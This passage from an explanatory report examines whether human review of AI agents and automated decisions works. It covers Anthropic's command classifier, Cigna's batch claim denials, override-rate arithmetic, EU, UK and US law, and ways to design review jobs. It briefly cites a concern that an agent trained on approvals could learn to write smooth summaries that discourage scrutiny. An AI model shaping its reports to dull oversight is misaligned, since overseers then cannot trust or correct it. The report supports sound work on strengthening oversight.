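The comparison has weaknesses. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic had a product change to justify. The comparison also left out safe commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The result therefore means little without the rate of false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, but it does not report how many of those blocks were mistaken.

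In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. The program switches to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A support desk could do the same with small refunds by replacing reflexive approval with a fixed limit and an automatic check against the order record. But the classifier's success does not carry over to every frontline decision, because some mistakes are harder to recognize than a command that deletes a database. A wrongly denied insurance claim, for example, looks much like a correctly denied one.

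### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In the best-documented case of mass approval, which did not involve an AI agent, doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed denials that a computer had selected. Two American news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported this in March 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. In autumn 2021 his doctor ordered a blood test, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of the company's medical directors, a doctor whose job is to review claims, had signed the denial letter.

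Cigna's PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis) system listed the diagnoses for which the company would accept each test or procedure. When a claim did not match, the software marked it for denial and passed it to a medical director. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

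At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in January and February. Even working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the director would have had less than ten seconds per claim. So the conclusion that nobody read the files doesn't depend on how Cigna calculated the 1.2 seconds.

Costs explain why Cigna wanted a signature but not a review. Processing an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small bill was often cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Reading each file could easily have cost more than that. But many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an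 insurer denies it on medical grounds, so Cigna still needed a doctor's signature.

The medical directors were qualified to judge the claims but lacked the time and information to do so. Each month they received a scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, although finding one would have required a test. Van Terheyden then took the case to an independent reviewer, a doctor who read his medical record and found, seven months after the test, that it had been justified. Cigna paid. Few patients pursue a denial as far as independent review. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

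Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that nobody went without care, because patients had already received the treatment. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025) reports that the company later said PxDx uses neither AI nor an algorithm, and that most patients pay nothing extra even after a denial. In an earlier statement, quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said that only a small subset of services goes through the system.

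Whether a matching list counts as an algorithm doesn't affect whether a doctor reviewed the claim. Cigna's point about costs to patients is stronger, although van Terheyden did receive a bill. The documents also don't establish how many of the denials were wrong, and many may have been correct under patients' plans. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, said it was meant to stop payments for unneeded or even harmful care. But the main reason to have a doctor review claims is to identify patients for whom an unusual test makes sense, which a list can't do.

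Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled that three plaintiffs had no standing to sue over PxDx, because Cigna had provided evidence that their insurance claims never went through it. He also found that the plaintiffs had not properly made out their claim for denied benefits, but allowed them to try again. He let them proceed with their claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. The plan said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx was enough. Drozd rejected a reading under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

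The court ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) explains, although Hilton calls the ruling a partial summary judgment. At that stage, a judge mostly takes the plaintiffs' account as true and asks whether the conduct they describe would break the law, so the ruling did not decide what Cigna's doctors did.

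No court has yet decided whether the 1.2-second reviews were lawful. One more plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the suit began. The filing also mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut.

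### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. Employers can easily calculate it, and a very low rate looks suspicious, as it did in the Polish employment offices. But it could mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer is absent. The formula makes the problem plain:

override rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

As before, *p* is the chance that an output is wrong and *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches an error. The new term, *f*, is the chance that the reviewer changes an output that was right. One number can't determine three unknowns. Here are three invented desks, each with 10,000 outputs and an override rate of 2 percent:

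| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer | Reviewer who overrides at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 180 | 180 | 20 |
| Good outputs changed | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| Total overrides | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors approved | 20 | 1,320 | 980 |

The most useful further measure is to have a second person independently check a random sample of approved outputs against the original records. Among 100 approvals, the second checker would expect to find about 13 errors missed by the inattentive reviewer and most likely none missed by the careful one. Because this difference is so large, the check takes far fewer cases than tracking a reviewer's alertness through the day. The second checker does need to be better than the first, or at least have more time.

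Checking whether overrides were justified identifies the third desk, where only one in ten was. An employer might create a desk like this by setting a minimum override rate, because reviewers who have to reject 2 percent of outputs can meet the target without reading any of them.

Records of the reviewer's work also help. If reviewers regularly approve cases without opening the order or the patient file, the review isn't substantive, whatever the override rate. An employer can check whether overrides rise when they should, such as in the week after a refund rule changes and the agent still follows the old one. A flat rate that week is a bad sign. The employer can also give several reviewers random shares of the same queue. If one overrides 6 percent and another 0.5 percent, differences in their cases can't explain the gap, though the employer still has to find out which reviewer is right.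 The employer can measure *d* directly by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the queue, as Anthropic's study did with its planted command.

Appeals are a poor substitute for these checks. If 5 percent of people appeal and all of them win, 95 percent of the denials still stand, and a company could present that as evidence of accuracy. People who appeal may also have stronger cases than those who don't, so their success rate may not hold for everyone else.

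### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they do not apply yet. Its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier of such a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

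The employer or agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months and tell workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace.

These articles expressly cover competence and authority, and they largely cover information. Neither mentions a minimum time per case or protection for a reviewer who refuses, although a regulator could treat both as part of the "necessary support". The duty to make people aware of automation bias is weaker still. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this duty is difficult to enforce and argues that the focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer with 24 seconds per case may be fully aware of automation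 bias and still be unable to counter it.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Much frontline work falls outside the rules. Annex III includes software that prioritises emergency calls or decides who is eligible for public benefits, but not software used at an ordinary refund desk.

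Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Under guidelines from European data-protection authorities, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

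The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court (the CJEU), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA had produced a score for a person who was then refused a loan. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved, which was that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that this was a factual finding. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which people do not have to invoke.

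Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the bank did not matter because the humans followed the score almost every time. The court set no threshold for this, and it was deciding whether a credit agency's score was a decision, not how carefully a bank employee must check one. An employer could still reasonably worry that a very low override rate will now count against it, even though a reviewer who examines every case and nearly always agrees could have the same rate.

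In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on a challenge by drivers whom Uber had shut out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the European Commission has since proposed to rewrite Article 22 so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The original wording applies until the EU adopts an amendment.

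Britain's rules on automated decisions changed in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act lets companies automate significant decisions in more cases than EU law does, except where they use sensitive data such as health records, but they must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act does not define "meaningful", so the courts and the data-protection regulator will have to decide whether a 24-second review qualifies.

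In the United States, the closest rules are state laws on health insurance. When the Cigna story appeared, California already required a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation of claims, and Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped software output would struggle to comply with state law. Several states' laws have since become more explicit. Since January 2025, California has barred AI tools from making denials based on medical necessity and required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make them. Texas prohibits automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

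Arizona's wording is the hardest to reconcile with signing in batches. But none of the three states sets a minimum review time, so a regulator would still need the insurer's records to show that an "individual" review took one second. The laws also don't apply to many patients, because most Americans with health coverage through work are in plans where the employer pays the claims itself, and federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules.

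### Ben Green's objection

All these laws assume that a properly equipped human makes an automated decision safer. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of the system's output do not reliably help. Green also argues that the promise of human oversight makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable, so agencies deploy systems they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When something goes wrong, the frontline operator can be blamed.

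Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system.

The Cigna case fits the second step well, although Green was writing about governments. A doctor's signature made the output of a matching list look like a medical judgement, and requiring a signature did not stop the company from building the system. The first step is too sweeping if it means that human review never works. People who checked speech-recognition notes removed most of the clinically significant errors, and Taobao's workers often stepped in before any alert. But these exceptions are consistent with Green's proposal, since an employer whose review works should be able to produce the evidence.

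One reply is that human reviewers can do more than catch errors. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that people in automated systems can also give reasons for a decision, answer for it and treat the person affected with dignity. Someone who has lost a benefit can appeal to a named reviewer, and a court can question that reviewer under oath. On this view, removing reviewers because they miss too many errors could leave people with decisions that nobody has to defend.

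Van Terheyden's experience supports only part of this reply. The denial letter carried a doctor's name, but that didn't help, and a second named doctor at the same company upheld the decision. The doctor who helped was an outsider who had no part in the original denial, read the record, and could overrule the insurer. Such an appeal would be just as useful if the first decision had been openly automatic.

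A nominal reviewer can make a decision harder to appeal. Under the GDPR and the British Act, people have a right to human intervention when a decision about them was solely automated. A company that has someone click "approve" can say that a human has already intervened. The person affected then has to persuade a regulator or a court that the approval was a formality, while the company holds the records of how long the review took.

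## Which job designs keep human review effective?

Even when reviewers have enough time, access to the records and the power to refuse, their employer may not know whether they catch mistakes. Most of the proposed remedies come from airports, ships, cockpits and hospitals, and researchers have tried only a few of them on people who review the work of AI agents.

### Seeded errors in airport baggage

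Many airports test their baggage screeners with seeded errors. For 1 to 4 percent of bags, the X-ray system adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of the bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the screen shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. Airports hope this keeps screeners expecting threats, gives them feedback and measures their skill.

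It measures skill reasonably well. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million planted items that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Some screeners get easier pictures than others, so part of the difference between their scores is luck. The part that reflects real differences in skill is the score's reliability. If a score has reliability *r*, a score from *k* times as many items has

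reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

At this airport, a score from 50 planted items had a reliability of about 0.43. By the formula, 150 items would give 3 × 0.43 / (1 + 2 × 0.43) = 0.69. On average, screeners had to see 125 items for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups, and 214 for 0.8, the minimum Buser and colleagues recommend if a score has consequences for an individual.

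The researchers also looked at covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found 79 percent of these items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the item, or about an 85 percent chance.

The study does not show that planted items make screeners better at finding real threats, because it had no comparison group that worked without them. Scores rose over the four years, but screeners may have learned to recognise the pictures. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect was small, since without the badly aligned items screeners would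 have missed 12.8 percent of planted threats instead of 11.7 percent. A screener who learns that the system planted nothing in a bag may also wrongly assume the bag is safe.

On a refund desk, the best planted errors would be copies of mistakes the agent has really made, such as a missed service fee, because mistakes a manager invents are likely to be easier to spot. The software also has to stop a refund with a planted error from reaching a customer. In the closest trial with an AI agent, Anthropic planted a dangerous command and most testers approved it, but the trial didn't test whether planting errors regularly would make people more careful.

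### The ship's bridge alarm

It is easier to check only that the reviewer is present and awake, as is done on ships. International rules require most large ships to have a bridge watch alarm, which the officer on duty must reset every 3 to 12 minutes, usually by pressing a button. If the officer doesn't, a light flashes. An alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later, and after another 15 seconds a second alarm calls the captain or another officer. The system guards against a lone officer falling asleep at night.

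In September 2013 the tanker *Ovit* ran aground in the Dover Strait while following a planned route that led over a sandbank. The officer of the watch was awake and monitoring the route on an electronic chart, but took 19 minutes to realise that the ship had grounded, according to Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. Someone can press a button every few minutes to show they are awake and still miss a problem like this.

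Office software has checks similar to the bridge alarm, such as keystroke counts, prompts to confirm that the user is still there, and approval buttons that work only after the reviewer scrolls to the end. These checks can detect an absent reviewer but not one who scrolls through every chat without opening the order.

Employers can check whether reviewers understand a case by asking them about it. Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers test new interfaces with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which a trainer freezes a simulated task, hides the screens and asks what is going on. A support worker might have to say what the customer wants and what the AI agent has already paid. This is too disruptive for daily use, but it would let an employer compare two designs before choosing one. Armstrong and Shah also suggest using a NASA questionnaire on mental workload, since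 a display can keep people informed and still exhaust them.

### Time limits and rotation

European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, followed by a ten-minute break or a different task. This limit probably comes from general research on vigilance rather than studies of X-ray screening, according to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's four-month test at an airport, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour, while 19 kept to about 20 minutes.

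In the long sessions, detection of planted items held steady when bags came at a low or average rate. When bags came quickly, screeners sped up and found fewer items as the session went on. An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez found a similar decline, with detection falling from 94 to 87 percent within half an hour at more than 5.4 images a minute. Buser and colleagues, who cite that study, suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. Their screeners could stop when they felt tired and averaged 35 minutes, so the study doesn't show that a compulsory hour would be safe.

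In a simulated hour of baggage screening (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), ten-minute breaks made no difference to detection, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress. Breaks are therefore better supported as a way to reduce distress than as a way to catch more errors. Slowing the queue probably does more to reduce errors than shortening the session. A support chat takes much longer to check than a bag, so an employer would have to find a safe pace by experiment.

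Rotation is easy to arrange if the same people can review closed chats and resolve escalations. It also gives reviewers contact with customers, who tell them when something has gone wrong. Rotation helps less if the other task is just as monotonous, or if reviewers rush to finish a quota before they switch.

### Scheduled manual work

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee agents should regularly do the underlying task without AI. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly urged airlines to have pilots turn off the autopilot and fly by hand more often.

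A 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, suggests what such practice should include. The pilots' hand flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If refund work is similar, representatives should practise working out what went wrong, since they are unlikely to forget how to issue a payment. The study did not test whether scheduled practice restores faded skills.

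Practice takes time because a person has to handle contacts that the agent could have closed. But if the employer picks those contacts at random from one type of case, it can also see whether customers come back more often after the agent handles that type than after a person does. The most likely failure is that managers cancel practice whenever the queue is long.

### Reviewing the risky cases

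Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers have time to check 200. A random 200 would include about four of the errors. If a risk score places 14 of the errors among the 200 highest-ranked outputs, reviewers who check those will see more than three times as many. About one in 14 of the outputs they check will be wrong, instead of one in 50, which should also help them catch errors, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

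The benefit of reviewing only doubtful answers depends on how well the system identifies them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 percent, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its output and the other 29.6 percent. Presumably the second system better identified its doubtful answers. An employer choosing between agents should therefore compare how much review each one needs, as well as its accuracy.

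In the example, the other six errors are among 800 outputs that nobody reads. An employer who checks only high-risk cases will never find them and may conclude that the ranking is perfect. Some random checking has to continue alongside the high-risk checks.

### Judging the case first

A reviewer on a refund desk could open the order and enter the sum owed before seeing the AI agent's figure, to avoid anchoring on it. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI summary of a product influenced people more when they read it before customers' reviews rather than after.

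Evidence from decision-making is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which making people commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, or delaying that answer, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three broadly similar measures failed. These measures were least effective for people who dislike effortful thinking.

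Reviewers can also find it hard to give up a first judgement. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their initial assessment, even when the AI was right.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to supervising agents. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks and the resulting drafts. Before judging the draft, some answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not add to mental load. But participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so an employer who goes by staff preference may choose the less effective exercise. Doing both may have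 been no better than doing one, or even worse.

Reviewers who judge a case first have to redo part of the agent's work. For a refund, that might mean comparing two sums, but for a contract it could mean reading the whole document. This method best suits cases where a mistake is expensive and the reviewer can reach an answer quickly.

### Screens that show what the agent did

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, a participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The agent logged three items in the cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

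The researchers then compared three ways to summarise the agent's finished work. Participants noticed 39 percent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks were not evenly balanced between the designs, so the gap is only a rough estimate. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to those steps.

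The final study compared an improved version of the list with the ordinary log. People worked faster with the list but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident with the list, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, than with the log, at 3.6. The list may have encouraged this by putting a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong.

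On a refund desk, the ticks should therefore come from the order and payment records and be easy to verify. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A reviewer can check "653 paid, 598 refunded, 55 outstanding" faster than a paragraph explaining why the refund was correct.

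At a handover, the worker also needs to know why the agent escalated. A customer who asked for a person and a customer whose payment the agent could not find need different first messages. Participants in the browser studies particularly valued seeing what the agent had looked for and failed to find.

### Reviewers who gain nothing by approving

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody review output if they benefit from its approval. Pollution inspections provide a strong test of this idea. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely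 to report falsely that a factory met the emissions limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from separating the auditor from the factory.

A support desk could start by paying reviewers for their time. Alibaba paid workers by volume, which gave them a reason not to intervene in the agent's chats. Paying a bonus for every error found would create the opposite problem, because reviewers would start to reject good output. Reviewers should also not report to a manager whose bonus depends on the number of closed chats. A small desk may not have enough people to separate these roles, and outside reviewers may not know the work.

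### What Mitchell and colleagues and the MIT group propose

Mitchell and colleagues combine many of these remedies in one programme. Their premise is that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires, because people practise less, lose track of the work and get used to approving it. They also say that if a developer trains the agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent could learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny.

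Under the programme, developers should design the system to ask for the reviewer's own view at important moments, to limit what the agent may do without approval, and to group related actions so that people can judge them together. Employers should schedule breaks, rotation and unaided work, teach reviewers what kinds of error to expect, and stop rewarding volume. If a reviewer misses an error planted as a test, the employer could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target.

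The position paper does not test the programme. Other researchers have tested redesigned displays, planted errors and questions about an AI's plan at least once each, with agents or similar AI tools. The case for breaks, rotation, unaided practice and separate roles comes from other kinds of work.

Oversight does not necessarily wear people down. In the silent-defect experiment, people found more defects after seeing their earlier results, and workers who resolve escalations practise diagnosis every day. Oversight is more likely to wear people down when they get neither feedback nor practice, both of which an employer can provide.

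Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also consider the objection that better tools will solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that a better display can't help someone who has been approving requests for six hours.

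Armstrong and Shah's recommendations focus on job quality. Besides clearer interfaces, they want employers to design jobs so that workers gain knowledge that can lead to a better position. They also recommend more training in the workers' own field, because someone has to be able to judge what the AI produces. They advise preserving teamwork because one financial company told them it was worried that people who used AI were collaborating less. These recommendations come from interviews and the history of automation, and the MIT group has not tested them as a package.

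Mobility is the main addition to Mitchell and colleagues' list. A support desk could promote good reviewers to a job in which they correct the agent's instructions. This would give reviewers something to work towards and let someone who knows the cases fix the cause of an error.

Armstrong and Shah favour random checks on reviewers, modelled on airport security, to discourage workers from using AI as a shortcut. Mitchell and colleagues also favour random checks, but mainly to detect when a reviewer's judgement is fading. Employers have to choose between these aims to some extent, because reviewers who expect punishment for every miss will protect themselves by flagging too much.

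### Doing without routine review

An employer could also stop having people review all routine output. Software would check every case, people would audit a sample afterwards, and anyone affected could appeal to a person. Some users of agents already work partly like this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often.

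In the earlier cost example, 2 percent of outputs were wrong, and a one-minute check that caught 40 percent of these $100 errors was worth its cost of $0.50. Suppose software now compares every refund with the order record and stops 80 percent of the errors first. Only about 0.4 percent of the remaining outputs are wrong, so the same check prevents

0.004 × 0.4 × $100 = $0.16

and is no longer worth making. A three-minute check that costs $1.50 and catches 80 percent of errors is worth making only when an error would cost more than about $470. Even this is generous to the reviewer, because the errors that get past the software are probably harder to spot.

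Dropping routine review works best when an independent record can settle most cases, the employer can undo a mistake, and the person harmed will notice it. Small refunds usually meet the first two conditions but may not meet the third if the AI agent pays too little, since many customers won't work out what they were owed. A refund desk therefore needs audits even if nobody complains.

Denied medical claims are a poor fit because whether a treatment was necessary is often a matter of judgement. A delay can also cause harm that a later payment can't undo, and Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Some laws also require a person to make the decision.

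Auditing one closed chat in 20 directly corrects only about one error in 20. Audits are useful mainly because they show the employer what the agent gets wrong, so the employer can fix it for later customers. Someone must therefore have the authority to change the agent's instructions. Appeals must go to a person who can see the record and overrule the first decision.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better agents will make oversight unnecessary, because a system flexible enough to serve people with different needs will sometimes fail. That is a good reason to keep looking for mistakes, but it does not justify asking a person to approve every small refund, since audits and appeals also find mistakes.

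### The refund desk, redesigned

At the invented support desk, the agent can close 690 of 1,000 contacts a day. Fifteen people now work there, down from 20 before the agent. The numbers in this design are illustrative, and an employer would have to adjust them to its own error rates and costs.

Software compares every proposed refund with the order record. If the sums don't match or the customer asks for a person, the agent passes the case to a worker, who receives the order, the payments, everything the agent has told the customer, and the reason it stopped. In the Taobao case, the worker would have seen the missing 55 before the agent said there was no issue.

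| Duty | Cases a day | Minutes each | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving escalations, including time to catch up | 310 | 14.7 | 4,570 |
| Approving refunds above $500 beforehand | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| Checking a random 5 percent of other closed chats | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Checking closed chats with a high risk score | 25 | 5 | 125 |
| Checking seeded errors | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Handling routine contacts without the agent | 72 | 5 | 360 |

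The total is 5,270 minutes, or 88 percent of the team's time. Handling the same escalations and giving every closed chat a one-minute review would take only ten minutes less.

For large refunds, the reviewer enters the sum owed before seeing the agent's figure. Approvals and checks take 340 minutes in total, which the team can cover in nine 40-minute turns. Reviewers take no escalations during their turns, so a busy queue can't take time away from the checks. They don't check chats they were responsible for, and their pay doesn't depend on how many chats they pass. When the checks reveal a pattern, an experienced representative corrects the agent's instructions.

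The random sample covers 600 chats in 20 working days, or 30 a day. If careful checkers find no errors in it, the true error rate is probably below 0.5 percent. The sample can also reveal a new problem within a day. If a change in the refund rules makes the agent get one chat in ten wrong, a day's sample has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one of the wrong chats.

Seeding four errors a day gives 80 in the same period. If the team catches 80 percent of them, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Each person sees only about five a month and would need more than a year and a half to see 100, so managers shouldn't use the scores to rank or discipline individuals.

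Everyone on the team spends two hours a week on routine contacts without the AI agent and handles about 24 in that time. If two trainees take half of the team's practice contacts, everyone else gets less practice, and each trainee still needs 39 working days to handle 700 contacts, twice as long as before the agent was introduced.

The desk can track its performance with a few measures:

| Measure | Source | Sign of trouble |
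|---|---|---|
| Agent's silent error rate | Random sample | A rise, especially after a rule change |
| Reviewers' catch rate | Seeded errors | A fall across the team |
| Quality of the risk score | Errors in risky chats compared with the random sample | Similar error rates in both |
| Justified overrides | Second check of changed outputs | Many changes to correct refunds |
| Late escalations | Handover records | Customers who got a wrong answer first |
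| Protected time | Planned and actual hours | Cancelled practice or checking |
| Strain | Staff survey, sick leave and resignations | A rise after the agent takes on more work |

If the error rate stays low for several months, the employer can reduce the checks on high-risk chats first. It should keep the random sample, which would show whether the agent had started to make a new kind of mistake.
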